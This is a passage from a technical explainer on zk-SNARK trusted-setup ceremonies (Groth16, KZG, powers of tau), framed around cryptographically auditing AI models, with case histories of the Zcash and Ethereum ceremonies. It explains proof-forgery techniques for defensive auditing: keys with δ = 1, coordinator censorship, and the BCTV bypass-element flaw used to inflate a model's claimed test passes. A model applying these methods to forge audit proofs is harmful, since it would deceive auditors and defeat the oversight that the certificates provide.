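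A search like this finds only keys that nobody contributed to. If one engineer had run the contribution command once and kept the random number, δ would look like any other point, and the engineer could forge proofs with C = −vk_x/δ.

### When the circuit changes

If the auditor adds a third case to the two-case audit, the new circuit needs a new phase 2. The polynomial t(X) gains the factor X − 3, L and R have to pass through one more point, and the numbers for k and S change. The new proving key needs these numbers divided by δ, and nobody can compute the divided numbers from the old key because nobody knows δ. Anyone can compute the undivided numbers from phase 1, but that gives a key with δ = 1, the kind that Veil Cash and Foom deployed.

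An audit of an AI model needs a new key if the circuit changes, for example to add or widen a layer, change the number of test cases or the scoring rule, round the weights more finely, or fix a mistake. The developer can keep the old key after further training if the architecture stays the same, because the weights are private inputs. It can also keep the key if the auditor replaces the questions with others of the same length or raises the pass mark from 990 to 995, because these are inputs too.

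Phase 1 does not need to be repeated if its string is long enough. In Kohlweiss and colleagues' version, a circuit with n multiplications needs the powers of τ up to 2n − 2. According to the *snarkjs* documentation reproduced on Pkg Stats, any project can start its own phase 2 from a shared phase 1.

Wrapping reduces the number of new phase 2 ceremonies. If the Groth16 circuit only verifies a proof from another proof system, a new model changes that inner proof but can leave the Groth16 circuit unchanged. However, the developer has to make two proofs.

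### What to check in a deployed key

An auditor who receives a Groth16 verification key can check the following:

- δ is neither the generator nor equal to γ. Keys from snarkjs have γ equal to the generator by design, so that alone is not a fault. zkSecurity's post says that γ and δ must both be random, but the proof by Kohlweiss and colleagues does not need a random γ.
- α and β differ from the generators, and so does the [τ] in the phase 1 file. A string to which nobody has contributed has 1 for all three.
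- The key belongs to the right circuit. The auditor compiles the circuit from its source code, recomputes the undivided points from phase 1 and compares them with the key by pairing. In the example, e([57]₁, [2]₂) has to equal e([13]₁, [1]₂), and both hide 13. Circuitscan's *Circom Build Zip* documentation describes downloads that contain the source, both keys and the verifier contract for this purpose.
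- The key has one point for each public input and one for the constant. If the commitment to the weights is missing from the public inputs, a sound proof can still be about another model.
- The verifier in actual use contains the key that the auditor checked, and not one from an earlier stage of the setup.
- The verifier rejects a forgery with A = α, B = β and C = −vk_x. Rekt reports that QuillAudits published a command with which anyone could run such a test on Foom's live contract, and the contract accepted the forged proof.
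- The transcripts of both phases lead to this key, every contribution in them has a valid proof, and each phase includes at least one contributor whom the auditor trusts to have erased their secret.

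## How a multi-party ceremony works and what one honest participant guarantees

Participants in a ceremony take turns building the powers of τ. Each one multiplies τ by their own random number, passes on the updated powers and deletes the number. The final τ is the product of all these numbers, so one participant who draws a good random number and deletes it is enough to keep τ secret.

### One contribution

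The ceremony starts with the string for τ = 1, in which every point is [1]. Each contributor then takes these steps:

1. Download the current string, [τ], [τ²], [τ³] and so on.
2. Draw a random secret number s, other than 0.
3. Multiply the first point by s, the second by s², and in general the i-th point by sⁱ.
4. Publish the new string with a proof of knowing s.
5. Delete s and the random data that produced it.

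Since sⁱ × τⁱ = (s × τ)ⁱ, the new points hide the powers of s × τ. The contributor does not need to know τ, because anyone can multiply a point by a known number.

Suppose Ines, Jonas and Kofi hold a ceremony in the group of 101 elements, with a string of three powers. The table shows the hidden numbers. In a group of realistic size, nobody could work them out from the points.

| Contributor | Secret s | [τ] | [τ²] | [τ³] |
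|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ines | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Jonas | 5 | 15 | 23 | 42 |
| Kofi | 11 | 64 | 56 | 49 |

For example, Jonas turns [9] into [23] because 9 × 5² = 225 ≡ 23 (mod 101). The final τ is 3 × 5 × 11 = 165 ≡ 64 (mod 101).

If Ines and Kofi collude, they know that τ is 33 times Jonas's secret. This doesn't narrow down his secret, because each possible value from 1 to 100 gives a different τ. They can also divide the point [64] by 33, which means multiplying it by 49, to get [5]. This is Jonas's secret in hidden form, and to read it they would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem, just like an outsider who attacks the final string directly. If Jonas has deleted the 5, nobody can get it from him later by theft, bribery or a court order.

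### Why each contributor proves knowledge of a secret

Kofi could try to cheat by discarding the string he received and publishing the powers of 7, which are [7], [49] and [40]. This string has the right form, and Kofi knows its τ. It also counts as a multiple of Jonas's string, because 88 × 15 = 1,320 = 7. But Kofi can't work out the 88 without knowing the 15, so the ceremony requires each contributor to prove that they know the number that multiplies the old [τ] to give the new one.

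A common way to do this is a Schnorr proof, named after the cryptographer Claus Schnorr. For the step from [3] to [15], it works as follows:

- Jonas draws a second random number, 20, and computes 20 × [3] = [60].
- He hashes the points [3], [15] and [60] to get a challenge, say 4.
- He computes the response 20 + 4 × 5 = 40 and publishes it with [60].
- Anyone can check that 40 × [3] equals [60] + 4 × [15]. Both sides are [19].

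The response does not reveal the 5, because the unknown 20 masks it. But anyone who can answer two different challenges for the same [60] must know the secret, because they can calculate it from the two responses. The response to a challenge of 4 is 40 and the response to a challenge of 9 would be 65, so the secret is (65 − 40) / (9 − 4) = 5.

*Implementing the powers of tau contributor*, a programming tutorial, uses a pairing instead. Jonas publishes [5]₂, and anyone can check that e([15]₁, [1]₂) equals e([3]₁, [5]₂). Kofi would need [88]₂ to pass this check with his own string, and he cannot compute it.

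These proofs must be secure even against an attacker who sees the other contributors' proofs and many points whose hidden numbers the attacker does not know. Kohlweiss and colleagues found that the original security argument for the most widely used ceremony protocol did not account for this. They showed, in the algebraic group model, that a slightly modified version of the protocol's contributor proof is secure in this setting.

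### Checking the transcript

The transcript lets an auditor who took no part check the whole ceremony afterwards. The auditor needs the successive values of [τ] (here [1], [3], [15] and [64]), a proof for each step, and the complete final string, but not the intermediate strings.

As with the KZG string above, the auditor uses pairings to check that e([56]₁, [1]₂) equals e([64]₁, [64]₂) and that e([49]₁, [1]₂) equals e([56]₁, [64]₂) in the final string. Each power requires two pairings, so checking a string with millions of powers is slow. *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* (Baghery, 2025) cites an estimate by the designers of that protocol that checking a single update could take 55 minutes for a circuit with about two million multiplications.

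The auditor can combine all these equations into one. They pick a random number ρ, multiply the equations by 1, ρ, ρ² and so on, and add them up:

e([τ]₁ + ρ[τ²]₁ + ρ²[τ³]₁, [1]₂) = e([1]₁ + ρ[τ]₁ + ρ²[τ²]₁, [τ]₂)

With ρ = 2, the sum on the left hides 64 + 2 × 56 + 4 × 49 = 372 = 69. The sum on the right hides 1 + 2 × 64 + 4 × 56 = 353 = 50, and 50 × 64 = 3,200 = 69, so the check succeeds. The check takes two pairings for a string of any length. The rest of the work is multiplying points by numbers, which takes less computation than pairings and can be spread over many processors.

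The contributor must not be able to predict ρ. A contributor who knew that the auditor would use ρ = 2 could publish [64], [57] and [62], where the second point is wrong by one and the third offsets the error. Both sides of the equation would then hide 22. Any other ρ except 0 would expose the errors. In general, the errors form a polynomial in ρ, and a random ρ practically always exposes them, just as a random test point does in a SNARK.

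The auditor also has to make two checks on individual points. One is to reject a string of zeros, because a contributor who used s = 0 would wipe out all earlier contributions. The other is to confirm that every point belongs to the right group, since the curves in use also contain points outside it. *KZG10 Ceremony audit report*, a security review of the software for a ceremony on the Ethereum blockchain, lists both among the checks that the coordinator makes before accepting an update. Contributors also have a reason to check the string they receive. If a malicious coordinator slipped in a point that gives zero when three copies of it are added together, the contributor's answer would reveal the remainder when s is divided by 3.

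### From fixed participants to open ceremonies

The first practical protocols required everyone to be present from start to finish. *Secure Sampling of Public Parameters for Succinct Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2015) had each participant publish commitments to their secrets before the computation began, so that the last participant could not choose a secret to suit the others' contributions. The participants then took turns over several passes, because the parameters contain products of different secrets that had to be built up in layers. For the payment system Zerocash, n participants needed 3n + 3 rounds, and each had to compute for 14,124 seconds, or almost four hours. If one participant stopped, the protocol could not finish, although everyone could see who was responsible.

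The cryptocurrency Zcash set up its parameters in 2016 with a protocol described in *A multi-party protocol for constructing the public parameters of the Pinocchio zk-SNARK* (Bowe, Gabizon and Green, 2017). *How do trusted setups work?* (2022) attributes the limit of six participants to the many rounds of communication. *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol*, from Electric Coin Company, the company behind Zcash, adds that the participants had to guard their hardware throughout.

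In 2017 Sean Bowe, Ariel Gabizon and Ian Miers published the protocol that most later ceremonies use. Participants make no commitments in advance. Each joins, contributes once and leaves, so a participant who drops out only delays the others. The protocol also introduced the two phases of today's Groth16 setups. According to Wang and colleagues, phase 2 runs four times faster than phase 1 and requires a third of the data transfer. Pruden and Matlala (2021) note that such a ceremony can in theory include thousands of people.

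Without commitments, the last contributor can influence the result. Kofi sees [15] before he chooses his secret, so he could try a million secrets and keep the one that makes the new string begin with certain digits. He still would not know τ, but τ would no longer be completely random. To prevent this, Bowe, Gabizon and Miers ended each phase with a random beacon, a public random value that nobody can know before a set time. The coordinator multiplies it into the string like one more secret. If the beacon produces 2, τ becomes 64 × 2 = 128, which is 27 modulo 101. Kofi could not foresee the 2, so he could not choose his secret to steer the final string.

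Some accounts credit the beacon with more than it can do. The proof of knowledge, rather than the beacon, stops a last contributor from discarding everyone else's work. Bottinelli credits the beacon, but such a contributor would already know τ before the beacon and could multiply in its public value. The beacon also can't keep the setup safe if all participants collude, although Wang and colleagues write that a secure beacon does so even if all of them are malicious. If Ines, Jonas and Kofi pool their secrets, they know that τ is 64 before the beacon, and once the beacon publishes its 2 they can compute the final τ, 27. Electric Coin Company states that the 2017 protocol needs one honest participant, just as the older one did.

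A good beacon is also hard to build. ZoKrates' *Performing a trusted setup using a multi-party computation protocol (MPC)*, the manual of a toolkit for writing circuits, suggests starting from lottery results, closing stock prices or a future block of a blockchain, and then hashing the value repeatedly. The hashing is slow enough that someone who can influence the starting value has little time to work out which choice would help. Miners can still discard a block they dislike, and both Kohlweiss and colleagues and Wang and colleagues regard block hashes as imperfect beacons.

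### Strings that stay open

In 2018, Groth, Kohlweiss and three others introduced updatable strings, the kind that PLONK uses. People can keep contributing to such a string after it is in use. *Perpetual Powers of Tau*, an entry in Ethereum's online directory of tools, describes a string that has been open to contributions since 2019.

An auditor can use an updatable string to avoid trusting strangers. The auditor contributes a secret, deletes it, and requires the developer to use the new string. The developer has to commit to the weights again, because the commitment depends on τ. The weights 5, 8, 11, 14 and 17 from the earlier example gave the commitment [23] when τ was 7. If the auditor's secret is 2, τ becomes 14 and the commitment becomes [3 × 14 + 2] = [44]. The auditor's contribution doesn't make proofs under the old string any more trustworthy. Customers who took no part still have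 to trust the auditor or another contributor.

Participants cannot add phase 1 contributions to a Groth16 key after phase 2 has begun. In the two-case audit above, the point for the private value k depends on 3 − 2τ. To change τ to 5τ, a contributor would have to multiply the part containing τ by 5 and leave the 3 alone, but the point encodes only the combined number. A new phase 1 contribution therefore requires repeating phase 2, which discards the earlier phase 2 contributions. Participants can still add contributions to phase 2, since δ multiplies or divides whole points.

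In 2021 Kohlweiss and colleagues showed that Groth16 ceremonies do not need the beacon. Earlier security proofs had required the ceremony to produce parameters as random as those of a trusted party. Kohlweiss and colleagues required only that nobody can forge a proof, even an attacker who contributes to the ceremony and sees every intermediate string. A selective last contributor can make τ slightly less random, but this does not help them forge a proof. Suppose only Jonas is honest and a forger succeeds against the final string. Someone could use that forger to solve a version of the discrete logarithm problem. They would run the ceremony with a point whose discrete logarithm is unknown in place of Jonas's contribution. The other contributors have proved that they know their numbers, so it is possible to extract these and divide them out, whenever and however they chose them. This leaves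 the discrete logarithm of the point.

The argument also covers past ceremonies that ended with a weak beacon, because Kohlweiss and colleagues count the beacon as one more malicious contributor. The beacon is therefore optional, and there is little reason to distrust an old ceremony merely because miners could have influenced its beacon.

### Replacing the coordinator

The 2017 protocol has a coordinator who receives each contribution, checks it and passes it on. The coordinator holds no secrets, and anyone can recompute their work, but somebody has to decide who goes next. *Powers-of-Tau to the People* (Nikolaenko, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2022) replaces the coordinator with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The contract accepts a valid contribution from anyone who pays the transaction fee.

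The fee is a serious obstacle, because every computer in the blockchain network has to repeat the checks. Ng and colleagues put the cost of one update to a string of about 1,000 powers at $315. In their design, Lite-PoT, the contract immediately checks only the proof of knowledge and treats the powers as correct until somebody submits evidence of an error. Since the contract keeps a short commitment to the string, a challenger only has to point to the error, and the contract then returns to the last valid version. This allows strings 16 times longer than before, but somebody outside the contract has to check every update and challenge bad ones.

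Lite-PoT also lets an operator merge many contributions into one update without learning any secrets. The combined proof has only three group elements, so the cost on the blockchain does not rise with the number of contributors. Even so, the longest string that Ng and colleagues consider practical has 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) powers. A single commitment using that string could hold about an eighth of the weights of the 250,000-parameter language model in South and colleagues' experiment.

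### How much one honest participant is worth

The guarantee requires at least one honest participant but does not prove that there was one. How likely that is depends on how the participants could fail. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of obtaining each participant's secret, for whatever reason, independently of the others. The attacker then obtains all the secrets in a six-participant ceremony with probability 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. With twenty participants, the probability falls to about one in a million. A Groth16 setup fails if either of its two phases does, so a setup with six participants in each phase fails with a probability of 3.1%.

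If everyone uses the same program, and that program has a 1% chance of leaking every secret, the probability of failure for n participants becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5ⁿ.

| Participants | Independent failures only | With a 1% chance of a shared leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 1.0% |

Both probabilities are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on them. After the first dozen or so participants, adding more barely reduces the risk, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared leak.

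A second program reduces the risk much more. If three of the 1,000 participants use independently written software that also has a 1% chance of leaking, the attacker needs the first program to leak and must also get the three remaining secrets. There is a 1% chance that the second program leaks them. If it doesn't, the attacker has a one in eight chance of compromising all three people. The total risk falls from 1% to about 0.13%.

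Wang and colleagues therefore recommend several official implementations, outside audits and enough documentation for participants to write their own software. In their survey of more than 40 ceremonies, many projects gave participants no alternative to the project's own code. Two programs that share a library for curve arithmetic or random numbers are also less independent than they look. Bottinelli also suggests varying the programming language and processor type.

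By the same arithmetic, making new strings too often raises the chance that at least one is compromised. *Layer 2 Coordinated Trusted Setup for Continuous CRS Generation* (Hassan and Rouhani, 2026) proposes regular ceremonies in which a randomly chosen group of network nodes makes a fresh string each time, to avoid relying on one old ceremony forever. The system drops nodes that stall or submit invalid contributions. But each new string needs its own honest participant. If every group had six members, each with a 50% risk of being compromised, a year of weekly ceremonies would have a 56% chance of producing at least one compromised string. The damage would be limited to proofs made with that string. Adding contributions to a single updatable string can only make it safer.

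### Other ways a ceremony can fail

Poor random numbers can make an honest contribution worthless. If Jonas's computer can produce only four billion different secrets, an attacker can multiply [3] by each of them until the result is [15]. The transcript is public and permanent, so the attacker can do this years later. Bottinelli advises contributors to use a standard cryptographic generator, feed it enough unpredictable data and stop if it reports an error. Contributors have also used physical sources such as lava lamps. Hashing such data together with the computer's own random numbers is safest, because the result is unpredictable if either input is.

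In an open ceremony, one person can contribute a thousand times under different names, so the number of contributions is a poor measure of safety. The repeated contributions do not harm the string, since a contribution can only multiply what is already there and cannot remove Jonas's 5. An auditor needs the list to include at least one person they trust, or better, several people who would never cooperate with each other. Contributors can identify themselves by publishing a hash of their contribution under their own name, and the ZoKrates software prints one after each contribution for comparison.

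A coordinator can combine fake identities with censorship. Suppose the coordinator controls Ines and Kofi, accepts Jonas's contribution, but secretly gives Kofi the string that Ines made. The final τ is 3 × 11 = 33, which the coordinator knows. The transcript runs from [1] to [3] to [33] and passes every check. Only Jonas can notice the problem, by looking for his contribution in the final transcript. For this reason, Baghery disagrees with the designers of the 2017 protocol, who left checking to the coordinator and volunteers. He argues that a ceremony is open to simple attacks unless either every user or every participant checks the final string, and he offers a faster batched check to make this practical. Participants who were turned away can complain publicly, and a smart contract makes it harder to turn them away.

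Checking also requires that the transcript survive. Wang and colleagues found that many projects had not kept the intermediate data from their ceremonies, and some had lost the final results. Nobody can now check those strings or safely extend them. Projects can guard against such losses by storing copies with several independent organisations.

Finally, contributors may fail to delete their secrets even when they try. Programs usually leave a number in the computer's memory after they finish using it. Programmers can add an instruction to overwrite it, but Bottinelli warns that the compiler, which translates the program into machine code, may remove the instruction because nothing reads the number afterwards. Special libraries prevent this, but they do not erase copies that the operating system has written to disk, so Wang and colleagues recommend using a computer only for the ceremony and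 never connecting it to a network. Some contributors have physically destroyed their computers.

A forgotten copy of a secret remains dangerous as long as anyone relies on the string, but an attacker needs a copy from every contributor. In the example, Ines's backup and Kofi's old laptop would give the attacker 33. Without the 5 from Jonas's erased disk, the attacker would still have to solve a discrete logarithm problem.

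## What the Zcash and Ethereum ceremonies did and what went wrong

Zcash and Ethereum ran two of the best-documented trusted setups. In 2016, six people made Zcash's first parameters on new computers, and some of them burned or cut up the parts afterwards. In 2023, Ethereum collected more than 141,000 contributions, and contributing took less than a minute in a web browser. No evidence has emerged that anyone obtained either trapdoor. Zcash was still open to forgery for its first two years, because the ceremony's public data contained points that should have stayed hidden.

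### Six people in 2016

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that can hide the sender, recipient and amount of a payment. Each private payment carries a succinct proof that it creates no money, so anyone with the trapdoor could have forged these proofs and created coins unnoticed. Zooko Wilcox, the head of Electric Coin Company, took one of the six places in the ceremony and gave the others to people he trusted. In the company's *The Design of the Ceremony*, he explains that he used invented names for three of them, even with the other participants, so that an eavesdropper would not know whom to attack. Two of the three were Derek Hinch of the security firm NCC Group and Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who had been sceptical of the procedure. The third, "John Dobbertin", stayed anonymous until 2022, when, according to Locke (2022), Edward Snowden, the former National Security Agency consultant and whistleblower,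 said in a video that he was Dobbertin.

Each participant bought a new computer, removed its wireless hardware and hard disks, and never connected it to a network. A second computer received the other participants' results over the internet and burned them onto a write-once DVD, which the participant carried to the offline computer. Wilcox wanted the discs partly as evidence, so that if someone later found a weakness in the DVD drives, investigators could search the discs for an attack that had used it.

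After three rehearsals, in which DVD drives and a network connection failed, the six participants began the ceremony on 22 October. Each took three turns, lasting about one hour, two hours, and 40 minutes, and the computation finished after 27 hours. These details come from Zcash's official account, which Bitzec, an offshoot currency, copied onto its site, replacing Zcash's name with its own.

Participants also took their own precautions. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a policy group, chose a computer shop only once he was in the car. He asked for two of the 13 identical machines in stock and let his boss choose between them. According to his log, *Oct 21-23 Run of ZCASH Paramerter Generation from DC Station*, a camera photographed the computer every ten seconds, and he cut up its memory chips with tinsnips at the end. Todd kept his laptop in a cardboard box lined with tin foil while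 he drove across British Columbia, and later burned the laptop with a propane torch.

Wilcox worked in a hotel room in Boulder, Colorado, in front of a film crew and the journalist Morgen Peck. Peck's IEEE Spectrum article, *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story*, describes the team smashing the memory chips and burning them in a fire pit as she watched. On the first evening, her phone began playing audio from the participants' video call, which she had not joined. Nobody had found the cause by the time she published. Eran Tromer, a co-inventor of Zcash's protocol who had once extracted a decryption key from the sounds of a laptop, told her that her phone was extremely unlikely to have picked up anything useful.

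### What outsiders can check about 2016

Anyone with the transcript can confirm that each contribution followed correctly from the one before, and can compare the transcript with what participants published at the time. Van Valkenburgh posted hashes of his six discs during the weekend. Five match the official list exactly, and the sixth differs by one character. The difference is probably a copying error, since he copied the hashes by hand and had already corrected another.

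None of this proves that anyone destroyed a secret. Wilcox admits that the six participants could have staged the whole event, including the videos, and kept copies of their secrets. Todd wrote in his account of the ceremony, quoted in CoinDesk (2016), that participants cannot prove to a third party that they did not collude. The videos, receipts and burnt chips make a conspiracy less likely, and so does the choice of participants, since Todd and Snowden had little reason to help the company forge money.

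Todd later raised a more damaging objection in *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*, a talk about the ceremony. He argued that the six stations were never independent because they all started from the same DVD of software. The disc contained hundreds of megabytes of ready-made Linux programs that nobody had examined, and a compiler released the day before. According to Zcash's account, anyone can rebuild the disc from a script and compare the two. Todd replied that the script specified the latest stable compiler instead of a fixed version, so a later rebuild would give a different result.

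Disconnecting the computers would not have helped against software that picked predictable secrets, because its author could work out the secrets without receiving any data from them. Participants also typed in random characters, but these helped only if the program used them. Such software is the shared leak in the probability table above, and having six participants instead of one does not make it less likely.

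Outsiders could not review the software before the ceremony because Wilcox kept it secret until afterward. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist in Lausanne, told Peck that only the participants' secrets should have needed hiding. The secrecy left attackers less time to prepare, but it limited the review to a handful of people inside the company. An audit of the ceremony concluded that a serious compromise was unlikely, according to Cryptonewz's *Zcash Audit Finds No Serious Issues in Launch Ceremony Security* (2017).

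### The larger ceremonies for Sapling

In 2018 Zcash replaced its first parameters in an upgrade called Sapling. Sapling uses Groth16, so it needed both phases of the setup. Phase 1, called Powers of Tau, ran from November 2017 to April 2018 and received 87 contributions. Phase 2 ran from May to August 2018 and received more than 90, according to Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC*. Volunteers signed up through a public mailing list or by contacting the coordinator.

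The new protocol let participants vary their software as well as their hardware. *Conclusion of the Powers of Tau Ceremony* (ebfull and jasondavies, 2018) reports that several participants used a separate program, written in another language by the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda. This answered part of Todd's objection, since a fault in the official program would no longer have exposed everyone. Other precautions were mostly for show. Andrew Miller, who had also taken part in 2016, and Ryan Pierce went up in a plane with a Geiger counter and an object from Chernobyl to generate random numbers. Todd called this security theatre and said that mashing a keyboard had been good enough for him.

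The checks caught at least one damaged contribution. In *Powers of Tau Operational Writeup*, the participant str4d describes submitting a file in which one point was not on the curve. The copy on the USB drive had the same error, so either the drive had failed or someone had tampered with the computer.

### Ethereum in 2023

Ethereum needed a KZG string for an upgrade that lets other networks store data on it more cheaply. The ceremony ran from 13 January to 8 August 2023, and the Ethereum Foundation counts 141,416 contributions. Participants waited in an online lobby, and the server picked the next one at random.

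To keep out automated sign-ups, the server required either a GitHub account or an Ethereum address that had sent some transactions before the ceremony began. At first a few transactions were enough, but in mid-April the organisers raised the minimum to 128 and then lowered it in steps to 8. About 93% of contributions came through Ethereum addresses.

The rules did not stop people from contributing repeatedly. The Foundation found that many contributions came from linked addresses controlled by single entities, and it advises against using the list to count unique people. PSE's *Retrospective* (2025), by the Foundation team that built the website, nevertheless refers to 141,416 contributors.

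Contributions can also outnumber people for innocent reasons. PSE's *Zkopru Trusted Setup Completed* (2021) reports 5,147 contributions from 369 people to the privacy project Zkopru, which had 16 circuits that each needed a separate phase 2.

An auditor can learn more from the 14 special contributions that Ethereum accepted in the first half of April. The contributors documented their methods under their own or their teams' names. Their sources of random data included a satellite, a self-driving car, a marble machine, a chemical explosion and a dog's dinner. A coordinator would struggle to fake all of these people, and a fault in the website's random number generator would not have affected secrets that came from elsewhere.

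The Foundation lists seven programs, written in five languages, that participants could run on their own computers instead of using the website. Four of them use the same library, blst, for curve arithmetic, which makes the programs less independent than the list suggests. The website used another library, and the other three programs used three more. The organisers commissioned two audits, one of the specification and its implementation and one of the server. The firm that audited the server had also examined a version of the website, which later changed in minor ways.

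The transcript is only 242 megabytes, or about 1.7 kilobytes per contribution, because it leaves out the intermediate strings. Anyone can run the check on the ceremony's website or with a separate script. As with the 2016 transcript, no check can show that any browser deleted its secret.

### How the major ceremonies compare

Other projects have run ceremonies to produce strings that anyone may reuse. Aztec, a privacy network, ran one called Ignition for PLONK and similar systems, and Aztec's *ignition-verification* gives its size and number of participants. *Perpetual Powers of Tau* supports Groth16 circuits with up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) multiplications. Pruden and Matlala give the number of participants in Tornado Cash's ceremony, and The Block's *Ethereum mixer Tornado Cash completes its trusted set-up ceremony* (2020) gives its completion date.

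| Ceremony | Curve | Powers of τ | Contributions | Dates | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zcash, first parameters | BN254 | One circuit only | 6 | 21–23 October 2016 | Transcript, offline for part of 2018 and then reposted |
| Zcash Powers of Tau | BLS12-381 | 4.2 million | 87 | November 2017 – April 2018 | Transcript and checking program |
| Zcash Sapling, phase 2 | BLS12-381 | Phase 2 only | Over 90 | May – August 2018 | Final parameters and checking program |
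| Perpetual Powers of Tau | BN254 | Over 530 million | 85 by January 2025 | Since 2019, still open | Archive of contribution files |
| Aztec Ignition | BN254 | 100.8 million | 176 | 25 October 2019 – 2 January 2020 | Contribution files and checking script |
| Tornado Cash, phase 2 | BN254 | Phase 2 only | 1,114 | Completed May 2020 | Unclear |
| Ethereum KZG | BLS12-381 | Four strings, 4,096 to 32,768 | 141,416 | 13 January – 8 August 2023 | Transcript, website and script |

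Filecoin, a data storage network, also used the Powers of Tau protocol for its parameters.

Ceremonies for long strings attract few participants because each contribution takes much more work. A contributor to Perpetual Powers of Tau has to handle files of about 100 gigabytes and usually needs a rented server. Projects that need long strings rely on dozens of contributors rather than thousands, which reduces security only slightly if the contributors are independent.

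Long strings are also harder to keep checkable. One person ran Perpetual Powers of Tau by hand, which PSE says caused difficulties when that person left. The team has since documented the procedures and promised to maintain the archive.

Users of a proof may depend on ceremonies they don't know about. According to Linea's *Trusted setup*, Linea, a network built on Ethereum, uses strings from three older ceremonies: Ignition, one by the Aleo project with 106 participants, and one by the Celo project with 55. Because Linea combines several layers of proofs, its security depends on each ceremony having had at least one honest participant.

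### Forgery without the trapdoor

On 1 March 2018, the Zcash cryptographer Ariel Gabizon found a mistake in the paper that described Zcash's proof system. The mistake had gone unnoticed during the 2016 ceremony. The ceremony's precautions did not protect against it, because an attacker could exploit it without any participant's secret, using only the public transcript and one valid proof.

The proof system was a 2014 variant of an earlier one called Pinocchio. As in Groth16, the verifier computes the part of the proof that depends on public values, and the prover supplies the private part. The prover must also send a copy of the private part multiplied by a secret number from the setup. Because the setup publishes multiplied points only for private values, the copy shows that the prover used only private values in that part. To illustrate the attack in the group of 101 elements, suppose the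 secret multiplier is 3 and each passed test adds 4 to the public part.

An honest developer whose model passed two tests sends [30]₁ as the private part and [90]₁ as the copy. The auditor computes the public part, [8]₁, and uses a pairing to check that the copy is 3 times the private part. All the other checks use only the sum of the private and public parts, [38]₁.

The developer now wants to claim six passes with the same proof:

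- The public part becomes [24]₁, so the private part has to be [14]₁ to keep the sum at [38]₁. The developer gets it by subtracting four copies of the public point [4]₁ from [30]₁.
- The copy has to become [42]₁, because 3 × 14 = 42. To get this, the developer must subtract four copies of [12]₁ from [90]₁.

The point [12]₁ is the public point [4]₁ multiplied by the secret 3. The developer cannot compute it without knowing that secret, and Pinocchio's setup does not publish it. The 2014 paper mistakenly listed such points among the parameters, and Zcash's ceremony computed them and left them in the transcript. A developer who has these points can make the false claim pass every check.

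*On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* (Gabizon, 2019) shows that one valid proof can be turned into a proof for any public values. In Zcash, an attacker could have turned the proof from an ordinary payment into a proof for one that created new coins. The paper also proves the system secure in the generic group model if the extra points are removed and the circuit's polynomials meet a certain condition. The US government's vulnerability database lists the flaw as CVE-2019-7167 and calls the extra points "bypass elements" (NVD, *CVE-2019-7167 Detail*, 2019).

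Checking the transcript could not have revealed the problem, because every point in it had exactly the form the paper prescribed. *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK* (Parno, 2015) had reported another error in this family of proof systems before Zcash launched.

### The cover story and the repair

Gabizon told only Sean Bowe, Wilcox and Wilcox's brother Nathan, the company's chief technology officer. They took the transcript off the internet. According to the company's later disclosure, quoted by the security company Sophos, they maintained a cover story that someone had deleted it by accident. For months, people could not check the 2016 ceremony. The company argued that revealing the real reason would have let attackers counterfeit money.

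The four waited for Sapling, which replaced the old proof system and its parameters on 28 October 2018, because an emergency fix would have drawn attention. The company's director of security learned of the flaw only after Sapling's release. The company then rebuilt the transcript from the participants' DVDs, which Wilcox had originally wanted as evidence, and published it again.

Other currencies had copied Zcash's code and parameters. On 13 November the company warned two of them, Komodo and Horizen, and both fixed the problem before the company disclosed it publicly on 5 February 2019. The company did not warn smaller projects, citing the risk of leaks. *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed 'Infinite Counterfeit' Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2019) reports that one of them, Bitcoin Private, was apparently still vulnerable on the day of the announcement.

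### Why nobody can rule out past forgeries

The company said it did not believe that anyone had exploited the flaw, but conceded to Hackett that it could not be certain. CoinDesk's *Zcash Team Reveals It Fixed a Catastrophic Coin Counterfeiting Bug* (2019) quotes the company's main argument, that very few people had the skill to discover the flaw. The company had also seen no unusual transfers and thought that few people had downloaded the transcript. These grounds are reasonable but not strong, because Gabizon found the mistake in a paper that had been public for four years, and others could have found it too. Andrew Miller, by then on the board of the Zcash Foundation, said the danger would have been greater if the project had distributed its transcript more widely, as is good practice.

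The blockchain provides a partial check on counterfeiting. Private payments hide their amounts, but everyone can see how many coins enter and leave the private pool. If more coins leave than entered, someone must have made counterfeits. Wilcox had called for a check on counterfeiting soon after the 2016 ceremony.

The check misses smaller thefts. Suppose owners have put 100 coins into the pool, and a forger creates 50 more and withdraws them. The public count shows a normal-looking balance of 50 coins, but the owners still hold claims to 100. The shortfall appears only when they try to withdraw more than 50. In the Zcash forum thread *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, users estimated that the old pool held about 200,000 coins and suspected that many owners had lost access to theirs. If so, a shortfall might never appear. Zcash faced the same uncertainty again in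 2026. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* describes a counterfeiting bug that Zcash's developers fixed that year in a newer pool, whose proofs need no trusted setup.

A forged proof about an AI model would be even harder to detect afterwards than counterfeit Zcash, because an auditor has no running total to check the number of certificates against.

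## Recovering the secret from the published string

Even if every participant deletes their secret, the final string still contains [τ]. Anyone who can solve the discrete logarithm problem on that curve can recover τ from it. The number of participants makes no difference, because the attacker needs only the final string. Against this attack, Ethereum's 141,416 contributions give no more protection than the six in Zcash's first ceremony.

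An attacker who recovers τ once can use an ordinary computer to forge KZG openings, and proofs for every circuit that uses the string, for as long as anyone accepts proofs made with it. A Groth16 verification key also contains [δ]₂, and an attacker who recovers δ can forge proofs for that key's circuit.

### The cost of a plain search

Cryptographers measure this work in bits. A curve has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps. If there is no special weakness to exploit, an attacker needs roughly as many steps as the square root of the group's size.

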